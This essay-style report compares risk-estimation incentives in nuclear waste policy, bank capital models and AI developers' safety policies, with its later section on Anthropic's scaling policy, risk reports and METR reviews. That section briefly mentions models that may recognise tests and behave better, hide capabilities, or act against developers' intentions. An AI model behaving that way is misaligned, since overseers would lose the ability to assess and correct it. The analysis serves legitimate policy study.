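*Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) puts the department's spending on the site at nearly $15 billion. *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that Congress has provided no development money for more than 15 years, while Finland has licensed a permanent repository.

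American nuclear waste remains in pools and casks at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor, according to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026). By September 2025, the government had paid utilities and other reactor owners $12.2 billion because it had failed to collect their spent fuel. Nobody has had to show that fuel stored this way would meet the repository's dose limits for a million years. The rule that risk must be bounded applied only to the repository, so blocking the project left the waste where it was, under a less demanding test.

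Yucca Mountain is still the only site where the law allows a permanent repository, though both parties now want alternatives. The Trump administration has signed preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for sites that could reprocess or dispose of nuclear waste. In August 2026, Nevada's two senators prepared a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, notes that the bill fits the White House's plan to look for willing states. According to Boger (2026), in *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain*, Nevada Democrats including Representative Dina Titus have also reintroduced legislation to end the mountain's status as the country's only repository site.

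## Banks that calculate their own risk

The Department of Energy estimated the doses from Yucca Mountain for a single licence application, which opponents could attack in public. Large banks estimate their own risk every day, mostly in private, and a lower estimate saves them money. They have done this since the 1990s, so economists can compare the estimates with what happened afterwards.

The saving is in capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and past profits instead of borrowing. Losses use up capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can lose a lot before its depositors are in danger. Banks generally find capital more expensive than debt, so they prefer to hold less. The minimum they must hold follows standards from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members write the standards into their own law.

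In 1988 the Basel Committee gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight and required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan, whether the borrower was sound or close to bankruptcy. The committee later made capital requirements depend more closely on risk by letting banks use their own models, from 1996 for trading and from 2004 for loans.

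These rules are milder than a bounding rule, because a bank can usually still take a high or uncertain risk if it holds more capital. But like a developer under a bounding rule, a bank is tempted to make the risk look smaller and better understood than it is.

### Value at risk and probability of default

Banks have mainly measured trading risk by *value at risk*, the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on a given share of days, usually 99%. At that level, a bank with a one-day value at risk of $100 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, but the figure does not show how much more.

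For loans, a bank estimates each borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. A formula set by regulators turns this estimate into a risk weight. The table applies the 2004 formula to a $100 million loan to a large company. It uses the committee's usual assumptions that the loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank loses 45% of it in a default.

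| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | $4.0 million |

Halving the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the required capital by about a quarter, or about $180 million on 100 such loans. The bank should expect one default a year if the true probability is 1%, and one every two years if it is 0.5%. A year with one default or none is quite likely in either case, so a supervisor would need many years or many more loans to detect the understatement.

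### What the loan data show

German banks began moving their loans to the model-based approach in stages in 2007, so for a time the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the standard formula. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this staggered introduction and data on individual loans. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

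An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reported that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. If a bank puts the probability of default at 1% when it is really 1.5% to 2%, it holds $7.4 million against the loan in the table instead of $8.4 million to $9.2 million. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often than other loans, although they had lower risk weights.

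*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, another paper on the German reform, found that banks did not underestimate defaults on loans that stayed under the traditional approach, where a low estimate saved no capital. This weakens the innocent explanation that the 2008 financial crisis caused the underestimates, since a model built in good faith on calm years would probably have predicted too few defaults for those loans too. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. Exxon's scientists and executives had similarly given different accounts of the same risk, though the evidence about the German banks comes from statistics rather than internal papers.

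American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company through one shared, or syndicated, loan. Each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower estimates, even after allowing for each bank's usual level of optimism. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they seem to have contained less information. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), found that banks' estimates could differ by as much as one percentage point on average across a whole portfolio.

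Banks can disagree about risk without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks and found that their default estimates varied widely, but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the disagreement to different credit models and private information. The evidence that banks set their estimates strategically is that the estimates fall as a bank's need for capital rises, which neither explanation predicts.

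### Trading losses and the JPMorgan case

Outsiders can test whether a bank reports its value at risk honestly, because losses should exceed an honest figure on about 1% of days, however strong or weak the bank's finances are. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) examined banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk substantially more often in the next quarter. In their first draft (2014), a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was followed by three times as many losses above the reported figure.

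A market crash could produce this pattern without dishonesty, because it reduces a bank's equity and brings losses that no model predicted. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The results supported the view that banks under-reported risk to save capital.

A bank can lower its risk figure without breaking any rule, because it has to make choices such as how to simulate price changes and how many years of past data to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand and found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible by itself, so a supervisor would have trouble objecting to any of them.

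The best-documented case of a bank changing its risk model when it was convenient is JPMorgan's in 2012. The bank's chief investment office invested its spare deposits, and traders in the office's London branch held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January the portfolio was losing money, and the office's value at risk was above its limit. The office adopted a new model at the end of the month. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then greatly enlarged their positions, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

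JPMorgan withdrew the model in May. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed a series of operational errors. In one, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were.

The Senate investigators wrote, in passages quoted by Common Dreams (2013), that managers largely ignored breaches of the risk limits or ended them by raising the limit. They also wrote that traders and analysts "frequently attacked the accuracy of the risk metrics" and proposed changes that would lower the results. This is good evidence that people in the office wanted a model with lower results. The spreadsheet error may still have been an accident, but people who want a low number have little reason to check whether it is too low.

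### Penalties for failed forecasts

Regulators expected banks to understate their risk, so from the start they compared the banks' forecasts with outcomes. Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day value at risk. Supervisors counted how many of the last 250 days brought losses above the one-day figure. An accurate model should produce two or three misses, and up to four had no consequence. A fifth raised the multiplier from 3 to 3.4, and further misses raised it until it reached 4 at ten.

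Suppose a bank's honest value at risk is $100 million, which means $300 million of capital. It reports $80 million instead and holds $240 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight misses a year. Eight misses raise the multiplier to 3.75, which returns the requirement to $300 million. The penalty cancels the saving only after the misses have accumulated, so the bank benefits from the lower requirement until then. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between lower capital requirements now and penalties later if supervisors detect the misreporting. A bank that is short of capital needs the saving now, which would explain why weaker banks under-report more.

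The count is also a noisy test. An accurate model will have five or more misses in about 11% of years by chance. If losses exceed a model's stated figure twice as often as they should, the bank will still avoid any penalty in about 44% of years.

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee made the test harder to pass by applying it to each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 misses in a year must use the standard formula instead of its own model. The committee also replaced value at risk with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, so that banks must account for the size of their worst losses.

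### The capital floor

The committee's second reform limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. The output floor, agreed in December 2017, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give, regardless of the bank's own models. If a bank held only company loans like the one in the table, with a standard weight of 100%, it would need at least $5.8 million for each, even where an estimate of 0.25% would otherwise reduce the requirement to $4.0 million. The bank would still save money by reporting 0.6% instead of 1%, so the floor limits the damage from low estimates without removing the temptation to report them.

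Critics object that floors discourage honest measurement. A bank whose accurate estimates already put it below the floor gains nothing from a better model. The floor also makes it hold the same capital for very safe loans as for somewhat riskier ones, which gives it a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. *US credit risk modellers prepare for life after IRB* gives some indirect support, quoting a senior modeller who said chief risk officers were reluctant to keep paying for credit models that US regulators were expected to drop.

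The German data count against the objection, because the banks' estimates were accurate for exactly the loans where they had no effect on capital. Banks need good estimates to set interest rates, whatever the rules require. In a research brief on their study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would protect financial stability better than more complex ones. Thomas Hoenig, a senior US bank regulator, went further in 2016, saying that the model-based approach to loans is "usually gamed pretty easily" (*Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*).

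### Risks with too little data to model

The third reform covers risks that a bank cannot estimate reliably, such as changes in the price of a bond that hardly anyone trades. A bank may include a risk factor in its main model only if it has either 100 observations of real prices in a year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. Otherwise, the risk factor is "non-modellable".

The bank may still trade the bond, but it must estimate its loss in a period of severe market stress and hold separate capital for that loss. It gets little credit for the chance that its other positions do well at the same time. The stress scenario must be at least as cautious as the bank's main model. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the largest possible loss.

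The charge is a cautious default that applies when data are missing, and good evidence can displace it. A bank that collects more prices can move the risk into its main model and usually pay less, so it gains by reducing the uncertainty. Doubt about the data makes the trade more expensive, whereas a bounding rule would have stopped it.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed abandoning part of this design for the largest banks. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the new rules would end the use of banks' own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. Banks could still use models for market risk, where data are frequent enough to calibrate them well. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*,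 Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the end of credit models the proposal's most significant departure from the Basel standard and said it would leave US banks with higher charges than their foreign competitors.

For market risk, the American proposal is more lenient than the Basel standard. It has no output floor and caps the requirement at the standard formula's figure, so a bank's model could lower its requirement but never raise it above that figure. Suppose the standard formula gives $100 million. If the bank's model gives $60 million, the bank would hold $72.5 million under the Basel standard, assuming the floor applied to this requirement alone, but only $60 million under the proposal. If the model gives $130 million, the bank would hold $130 million under the Basel standard and $100 million under the proposal. The proposal would also reduce the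 charge for non-modellable risk factors.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by six votes to one. Barr, who dissented, warned in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that other countries would drop the floor too and that standards could fall everywhere. Basil (2026), writing for the campaign group Better Markets, objected that the proposal would rely more on internal models for market risk even though such models failed in the 2008 crisis. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff told Barr that requirements for market risk alone would fall by about 6% after related changes to the stress test, but that requirements for trading activities as a whole would rise moderately. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that Bowman expected to finalise the rules shortly.

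The stress test is a separate check in which the Federal Reserve uses its own models to project how large banks would fare in a recession. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose more about these models. Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also shows banks which risks the models miss. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that banks would use the disclosures to game the test. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted its transparency changes in September.

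The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, but it has been more hesitant about the new market risk rules. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reported in June that the European Commission wanted to wait and see what the United States and Britain would do. Alves (2026), in *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado*, explains that the framework remains, with a three-year cushion to prevent an abrupt rise in capital requirements in 2027.

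The Commission is also working on permanent changes. Wilkes (2026) reported on December 3, in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that the Commission would probably drop a planned discount for banks that use the standard formula. Bautzer (2026) found, in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, that the temporary relief had done little to persuade European banks to use their own market risk models. This gives the critics of strict rules some support, since banks can stop modelling if they find the conditions too costly.

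### Checks that need frequent losses

Supervisors can test a trading model because it makes about 250 forecasts a year. Loan models take longer to test, but a bank with 1,000 similar borrowers and a true default probability of 1% will see about ten defaults a year, and five or fewer in only about 7% of years. If the bank claims a probability of 0.5%, a few years of records will probably show that its estimate is too low.

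Even banks' records are too short to measure the most extreme losses. The loan formula is meant to provide enough capital for all but the worst year in 1,000, and no bank has close to 1,000 years of data. Regulators therefore fixed that part of the calculation themselves and let banks estimate quantities they can check against outcomes, such as the default rate.

No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and a few years without a catastrophe cannot replace it. A decade without one is 99.9% likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and still 99% likely if it is 1 in 1,000.

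Penalties for failed forecasts also work only if the failure is survivable. JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on its London portfolio and still made a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012. Supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement after a loss of that size, but they could not correct an AI developer's estimate this way if the first error were catastrophic.

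## AI companies that had to rule out dangerous capabilities

AI developers have no past catastrophes to check a risk estimate against, so they test what their models can do. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, its developer does not need to know how many people would try. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its safety policy on this idea in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels.

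### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version built on that promise. It listed capability thresholds, at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough, and the stricter safeguards each threshold required. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered basic protection against misuse and opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from thieves without state backing.

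| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risk from models with misaligned goals is acceptable |
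| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

Anthropic fully assessed a model when its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) was about four times that of the last fully assessed model, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. The assessment had to show that the model was well below each threshold. If Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing", it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This *rule-out standard* is a version of the bounding rule, because missing evidence counts against the model.

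Anthropic's rule was looser than one with a numerical limit, since the company never defined "acceptable" as a probability. If a model failed the assessment, the first response was stricter safeguards. Anthropic would halt only if those safeguards were not ready, and even then it could use other measures to reduce the risk in the meantime. A halt was more likely at the upper thresholds, because the company had not yet worked out what the safeguards would be.

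### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. It had not found that the model could do so.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which required stronger safeguards under its own policy. It did so although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August.

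Both companies acted against their immediate interest, since the filters that block dangerous requests cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers. But neither had to withdraw a product, just as a bank that must hold extra capital against a rarely traded bond can still own the bond. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost.

### The zone of ambiguity

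Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the evidence fell in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them does not show that a novice with a model's help would succeed in a laboratory.

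Anthropic supported an extensive trial of real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Even a reassuring result would have left a loose upper bound on how often novices succeed. If 50 novices use a model and all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of similar novices is 6% by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, and this bound applies only to the model they used.

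The evidence has since become somewhat more worrying. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company kept strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results" in trials of this kind (reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic's own rule required stricter safeguards for a model when the company could not rule out dangerous capabilities. But governments mostly required proof of harm, so the same evidence gave them no reason to act. Anthropic complained that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

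### The revision of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy, citing the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could not meet on its own. It pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that a security standard designed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

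Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The rule-out standard remains mainly in the industry recommendations. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. It expects to meet some of these recommendations but will not commit to following all of them alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to stay in line with the recommendations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

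The company also began publishing a *risk report* every three to six months, in which it argues for a particular assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. A worrying assessment no longer commits the company to a halt.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He did not think, however, that the company had made unreasonable calls.

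Outsiders rarely get such direct testimony about the temptation to understate a risk. Karnofsky was defending a change he had wanted for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. As an employee, he also had a reason to deny that anyone had given in to the temptation. His account is good evidence that the temptation existed but does not show that Anthropic produced a falsely precise estimate because of it.

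The account also fits Anthropic's 2025 decision. Anthropic admitted that a model might have crossed the lower weapons threshold, which meant adding some filters and doing some security work. The same admission at the next threshold could have set its development back by years, and Karnofsky felt the pressure at that threshold.

### The case against the revision

Critics saw Anthropic dropping its commitment just as it was about to constrain the company. A promise to stop does little good if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes likely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, lists the charges of Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important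 decisions. The old policy had led Anthropic to build better safeguards, but nobody had seen it stop a model.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He also thought that waiting until the last possible moment, which might come fairly soon, would have looked worse. He thus answered the charge of bad faith but conceded the critics' point about timing. Amodei also defended the change, saying it was necessary for flexibility.

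Later events give each side some support. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed part of their training after a wave of incidents with misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. A company can evidently slow down without a rule forcing it to. But each company chose when to slow down and by how much, and outsiders cannot tell what finding would make either stop.

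The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, makes the more basic objection that frameworks of this kind imply a confidence nobody is entitled to. A company that pairs thresholds with safeguards suggests that it will recognise a dangerous capability in time and knows what would contain it. The zone of ambiguity casts doubt on the first assumption, and Anthropic never finished defining the safeguards for its upper thresholds. The company now admits that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what safety will then require. Karnofsky still credits Anthropic's framework with making its models harder to misuse for weapons than they would otherwise have been.

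### A survey of sixteen employees

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

Under its old policy, Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could replace a researcher if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. By 2026, models were scoring too well on most of its tests of this type for the results to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

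The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have chosen whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the survey would have supported only the claim that the chance of the model having this ability was below 50%. It is false precision to conclude from such answers that the risk is very low, unless other evidence narrows the range.

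Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers implied low risk. According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then chose the lowest option, and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a no. Similarly, the developer in the invented example assumed that its lost safety tests had gone like the rest.

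The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. ASL-4 was in the title, and according to the opening line, the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table under a heading for capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR added that its own trials had made it doubt how well people judge AI's effect on their work.

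Checking only the unwelcome answers is an uneven standard, which justifies suspicion. Anthropic also ran the survey under the old policy, when Karnofsky felt the pressure. However, METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that the company had pushed the five employees hard. METR learned of the missing answer from Anthropic and expected the company to correct the report.

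METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but progress might still become dangerously fast if people only chose the direction of research while models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the published evidence did not support it. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. METR agreed because of its own tests and because, during months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. People would probably have noticed if it had been, so the lack of reports is some evidence that it wasn't. But a company applying a rule-out standard has to decide before release, when it doesn't yet have this evidence.

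METR recommended that future surveys include more respondents, use neutral wording and let respondents choose a probability below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document, on August 14, 2026. It covers models up to mid-July, including one that the company did not plan to release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that two of the four ratings became more severe, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

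The other rating Anthropic raised was for known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had discovered that the biological safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had not covered everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. The February risk report therefore did not account for the gap, and the risk it stated was too low. This could have happened without anyone deliberately understating the risk, because Anthropic had wrongly assumed that the safeguards were working everywhere.

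The ratings are words such as "low", so they cannot be falsely precise like the reactor risk of 1 in 20,000. But readers cannot compare "low" with a tolerance limit, and no later event could clearly prove it wrong. Cotra, who works at METR, complains that companies' claims about these risks are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She also thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months, because nobody knows how suddenly AI systems that improve AI might become much more powerful.

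One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on combining words such as "unlikely". Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment that is both undetected and present in all settings is "very unlikely", based on four reasons that each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The reasons are its experience with earlier models, its experience with models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, the way it trained the new models, and the results of its alignment tests.

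Four moderate reasons for ruling out a danger make a stronger case if they are independent. Suppose the odds of danger start out even, and each reason alone would cut them by a factor of four, leaving a 20% chance. Four independent reasons would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, but if all four rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could stay close to 20%. The Reactor Safety Study faced the same difficulty with control rods, which might all fail from a single cause.

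One possible shared weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation, along with the possibility that models are better at hiding what they can do than the company believes.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the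 public version also led them to think that Anthropic's oversight of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light and covered only the internal version of the report, so its agreement with Anthropic is limited reassurance. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do great harm, each more capable model needs a new estimate. The evidence in this report would not be enough by itself to show that a more capable model's risk is also low.

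### A factor of two

METR's third review, in November, was again about automated research. Under the July policy, the threshold for automated research is crossed if AI can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one, so if models would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, measured in effective compute, they would instead improve by a factor of 81.

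In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. At that pace, the yearly improvement in the example would be a factor of about 76 instead of 81, a difference that nobody could measure reliably.

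The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it was falsely precise because it left out an uncertainty that extended across the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

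Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that its models were below the threshold for automated research, so stricter requirements would have applied if a model had plausibly crossed it. Under the July policy, the threshold counts as crossed only if the company determines that it has been. For this threshold, Anthropic has therefore moved from something like a bounding rule towards something like a proof-of-harm rule, which favours the developer when the evidence is uncertain.

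Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

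Employees' impressions were much less useful. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may fail.

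### Whether the reports became franker

Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once a worrying conclusion no longer required a halt. The August report partly supports this prediction. Anthropic raised two ratings, disclosed the gap in its biological safeguards and listed ways in which its argument might be wrong. It also described mistakes in training and in the supervision of its own AI agents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers these disclosures, which were all voluntary and in some cases alarming.

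It is hard to know how much of this frankness came from removing the penalty. The models had become more capable by August, so an equally candid company might have raised its ratings under the old policy too. Anthropic had also begun to invite outside reviewers, who were likely to notice omissions. There are only two risk reports to compare, and the first came out with the new policy. Anthropic published nothing quite like them under the old policy, although its May 2025 report on biological safeguards was a forerunner.

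The statement about the factor of two is evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic was less open about the uncertainty in public than in private even though crossing that threshold would no longer have forced a halt. Anthropic still had other reasons to prefer a lower figure, such as the attention a faster pace would attract from governments and the public.

Competition gives the company a further reason to withhold evidence, whatever its policy requires. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had mattered most to those conclusions, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so it would not necessarily have made Anthropic look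 worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

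## AI legislation and the charge that the other side exploits uncertainty

Anthropic could drop its rule-out standard because it had written the standard itself. Only a law could require every developer to bound the risk, and lawmakers have mostly chosen other kinds of rules for AI.

### Who has to prove what

The strictest well-known proposal came from campaigners. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Development would stay prohibited until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five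 Nobel laureates.

The statement sets no tolerable level of risk and describes no test that a developer could pass. A sizeable minority of doubters could keep the prohibition in place without explaining how a disaster might happen, so supporters of the prohibition gain if the risk stays uncertain. Consensus is an achievable condition, since scientists reached it on smoking despite a well-funded campaign against it. But they agreed that smoking was harmful, and it is usually harder to agree that something new is safe.

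The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a bounding rule. Companies that sign its safety chapter must set criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin for the uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards. They may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Greater uncertainty should mean a wider margin, so developers gain by understating the uncertainty. Signing is voluntary. Each company also writes its own criteria, so it can make the test easier by choosing lenient ones.

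The main state AI laws require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law makes a developer show that a model's risk is below a limit before releasing it, so developers can release models while the risk is uncertain. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This ban could apply to deliberate false precision, but probably not to honest overconfidence.

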